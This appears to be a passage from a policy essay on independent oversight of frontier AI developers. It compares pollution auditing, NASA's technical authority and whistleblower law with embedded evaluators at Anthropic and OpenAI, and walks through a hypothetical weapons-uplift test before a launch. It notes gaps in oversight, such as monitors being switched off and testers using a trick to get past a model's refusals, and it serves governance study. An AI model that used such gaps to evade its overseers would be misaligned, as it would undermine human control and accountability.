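In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 plants and changed these terms for them. They assigned the auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

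Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Plants then reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

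Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if no one had repeated the measurements. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, although a second group of testers could redo a sample of an AI company's tests.

AI companies still mostly choose their own assessors. In September 2026, Anthropic picked the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though Anthropic thinks pooled or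 government funding would be better. If developers paid into a common fund and an independent body assigned the assessors, the arrangement would resemble Gujarat's. But a company may hesitate to give an assessor it didn't choose access to its most valuable secrets, and a newcomer would need months to learn its systems.

For a safety team inside the company, a separate budget mainly means computing power that no capability manager has to approve. OpenAI's unfulfilled promise to its Superalignment team shows that announcing a percentage of computing power isn't enough. The team would need its own allocation, with records that let the board see how much the team received.

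### NASA's independent engineers

While the shuttle Columbia was in orbit in January 2003, engineers asked for pictures of the wing that foam had struck, and managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded later that year that NASA's safety organization depended on the shuttle program for resources and couldn't do detailed analyses of its own. Cost and schedule pressure could therefore influence safety decisions without anyone intending it.

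The board recommended an independent technical authority with several powers that program managers had held. It would set the technical standards and alone could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or program costs. The power over anomalies addressed managers' habit of treating foam strikes as routine, since a manager who wanted to launch would no longer decide what was normal.

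NASA set up the authority in 2005 under its chief engineer and gave named engineers personal responsibility for particular standards. In 2006 NASA moved much of the authority to engineering leaders at its centers. This brought the authority closer to the people with the expertise, but also to the programs it was meant to check.

An early test came in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

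This was a clear improvement on the teleconference before Challenger's last launch, which no safety representative attended. In 2006 the objection reached Griffin before the flight, and he personally took responsibility for overruling it. But Scolese and O'Connor could not stop him from launching. The shuttle's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, just as safe returns with damaged O-rings before the Challenger accident didn't prove that the O-rings were safe.

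The shuttles flew 22 more times after Columbia without another fatal accident. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in fatal accidents, and at that rate there would have been about a two-thirds chance of 22 safe flights even if NASA had changed nothing. NASA had also started to inspect shuttles in orbit and prepared ways to repair them, so we can't tell from the record how much the technical authority helped.

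Stop authority may also make people less willing to report problems. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration began asking pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many pilots feared that the agency would use the reports to punish them, so a year later it had NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, collect them instead. An AI company could similarly let engineers describe problems in confidence to an embedded researcher, while someone else decides whether to stop a launch. The researcher would need permission to describe the danger to others without naming the person who reported it.

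### Taking a disagreement to the board

OpenAI's board committee on safety and security has more formal power than almost anyone else who reviews the company's models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticized OpenAI's for-profit restructuring, reports that the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release. Under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured in 2025, directors making safety decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders stand to gain.

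The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony doesn't show which models were affected or for how long, but it is better evidence of influence than a written policy that nobody has invoked.

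However, a committee can only stop what it hears about. In late June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests that later led to the Hugging Face break-in, and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff, and its members are part-time directors. All of them except Kolter also sit on the board of the for-profit company. OpenAI's agreement required a second independent director by late October, but the company had not named one by September.

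Giving the head of safety the right to meet the committee without other executives would address part of this. Bypassing the chief executive might use up some of the head of safety's goodwill, and would probably be possible only a few times. Regular private meetings would use up less goodwill than emergency ones, because scheduling one wouldn't signal that something was wrong.

### Protection from dismissal, and fixed terms

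The case for protecting safety staff rests more on evidence that speaking up is risky than on proof that protection works. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 percent of cases where an employee spoke up under their own name, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

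European law protects some people in boundary roles. A bank can't remove its head of risk management without the approval of the board members who supervise management. A data protection officer checks that a company handles personal information lawfully, and the company may not dismiss or penalize the officer for doing that job. Neither rule prevents dismissal for misconduct. If OpenAI had needed its board committee's approval for the three dismissals in October 2026, it would have had to show the evidence to someone outside management.

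Such protection may lead managers to share less with the person, since they can't easily remove someone who turns out to be careless with secrets. It also does little to prevent sidelining, because a company can keep a protected officer on full pay but stop inviting them to meetings.

Rotation works in the opposite way, by moving people before they grow too close to the teams they check. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied a bank in Argentina that regularly reassigned its loan officers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. They knew a successor would find any problem they hid, and that this would hurt their careers more than reporting it themselves.

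An AI company could use the same effect by having a second safety researcher review each capability team's open problems every year or two. But much of what an embedded researcher knows isn't written down, so a successor couldn't read it the way a new loan officer reads a borrower's accounts. The health physicist in Huising's study who could tell when a laboratory was tense had worked at the university for 40 years. A company could keep some of that knowledge by having the old and new researchers overlap for a few months, or by rotating only the person who judges borderline results.

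### What three sets of rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers internal responsibility in the most detail. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but developers that sign can use it to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to decide who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that the whole process is adequate. They also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

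The code treats some protections for staff as signs of a healthy risk culture. These include letting employees challenge decisions about risk, telling them every year about the whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against people who report serious risks to the authorities.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance that ensures staff follow it. It doesn't tell them to appoint an independent safety officer or give anyone the power to stop a release. Its protections for employees are more specific:

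- **Who is protected:** staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- **What they can report:** a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law.
- **Where they can report it:** the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem.
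- **What the company must provide:** an anonymous channel, monthly updates to the person who reported the problem, and quarterly reports to its officers and directors.

If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That could help an employee whose company says it fired them for misconduct. But outside evaluators aren't on the list of protected recipients, so this part of the law would not obviously cover a safety researcher fired over messages to an organization such as METR. A capability researcher who discovered a danger by chance would also have to rely on California's broader employment laws.

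New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach to published frameworks and internal governance. It has no detailed whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labor law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial danger to public safety.

Companies can meet such duties without naming a person who is accountable for the outcome. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the European and Californian rules, makes one subsidiary responsible in the United States and another in the EU. The Irish subsidiary's board oversees the risks for European purposes. Several executives, including the head of preparedness, can propose changes to the framework, but the legal department manages the process.

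### Outsiders who work inside the company

An embedded assessor is an employee of an outside evaluation body who works inside an AI developer under agreed terms of access. The arrangement is meant to combine the closeness of an embedded researcher with a salary and career that the developer doesn't control. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late. The Hugging Face incident began much earlier, during development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an outsider with access only to the model can't examine those.

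Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most ambitious promise on September 12, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Independent evaluators would work inside the company permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day.

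In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access", and that Accenture and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, were also evaluating its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now had desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices.

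The promise about publication has worked less well. Anthropic kept the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. From METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions on risk and tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

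These terms are still better than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an earlier part of the company's work for METR. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, perhaps because the reviewers had seen much less.

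Deeper access also let METR give a second opinion on a disputed threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had spent months clarifying how to read its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Other outsiders could do little more than compare the wordings, while METR could check the wording against what was happening inside the company, though it had no power to make its reading binding.

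### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, OpenAI said it wanted safety assessors to challenge its assumptions and examine its safety cases, including whether staff had followed the conditions in them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, Apollo Research tests whether models work against their developers' intentions, and Goodfire studies how models work internally.

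| Assessor | Planned work | What it can examine | Control over the work and its publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | The internal workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |
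| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A few models, their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests | Controls its report, apart from redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |

The work is valuable because outsiders have rarely been able to look at a company's largest training run, but it falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling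 a commitment under a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The largest gap is in conversations with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, as saying only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

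Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Unless the engineer is already on the approved list, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI about the contact before hearing the details, and few people would take that risk after the October dismissals. Even if the engineer is on the list, Apollo can't publish the information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the conditions of Apollo's work as essential.

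OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some limits are reasonable in a first trial, because assessors who could read every message would also see customers' data and colleagues' private conversations. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, which will show whether access grows.

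Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed public procedure for disputes. A disagreement about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee will receive the full report without redactions. OpenAI still chooses the assessor and covers the cost of computing, but Transluce isn't taking payment for the pilot, so it has no fee to lose.

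### The pre-launch case under three designs

The hypothetical developer from the weapons test is two weeks from a release. People who used its model produced nine workable plans, compared with four from people who didn't. A classifier would take five weeks to build. The outcome depends heavily on who brings the test result to the launch team.

**An embedded adviser** belongs to the launch team and reports to its leader. The adviser's main advantage is being able to raise problems early. The adviser could try a smaller version of the test on an early model eight weeks before the release and warn the team while it was still choosing its safeguards. The classifier would then be ready with three weeks to spare, and no one would have to argue about the release date.

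If the adviser gets the result only two weeks before launch, the same position becomes a weakness. The launch team's leader, who decides the adviser's next pay raise, asks whether nine against four could be chance, and the adviser can honestly answer that it could. The team will probably launch on schedule with a crude filter and a promise to add the classifier later. *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (National Academies, 2025) gives an example of this problem, in which data scientists who worked closely with users had less authority than the rest of their team and had to compromise on methods they thought important.

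**A separate team with stop authority** reports to the board and has its own testers. Under a rule the company adopted months earlier, a release waits if the team can't rule out that the model would give serious help with a weapon. The team blocks the release, so the launch engineers have to offer a compromise. They propose the restricted launch for verified business customers, because otherwise they would have to wait for the classifier until three weeks past the planned date.

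This team is more likely to hear about the problem late, because launch engineers who know the team can stop them may hand over the model only when the rules require it and answer questions narrowly. The team will also stop some harmless models, since chance can produce a gap like nine against four. If it blocked every release on such a result, this test alone would delay about one harmless model in eleven. After two or three false alarms, executives might start looking for a way around the rule.

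**An outside assessor** has a desk in the building, a six-week assignment and terms like Transluce's. The assessor has no stake in the launch and reads the testers' transcripts as a newcomer. The assessor might find that five of the nine successful plans came from people who used the same trick to get past the model's refusals, which would make the danger easier to reproduce than the summary suggested.

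But an assessor who started on the day of the test result would finish four weeks after the launch. The terms don't let the assessor hold the release, and the route to the board committee exists mainly for disputes about access, redactions and other conditions of the work. While the model remains internal, the assessor can't publish anything about it. Once customers have it, the company can still ask to remove the details of the trick, with good reason, since publishing them would help attackers. The assessor could do much more for the next release, when the launch team would know that an outsider would compare its decision with the evidence.
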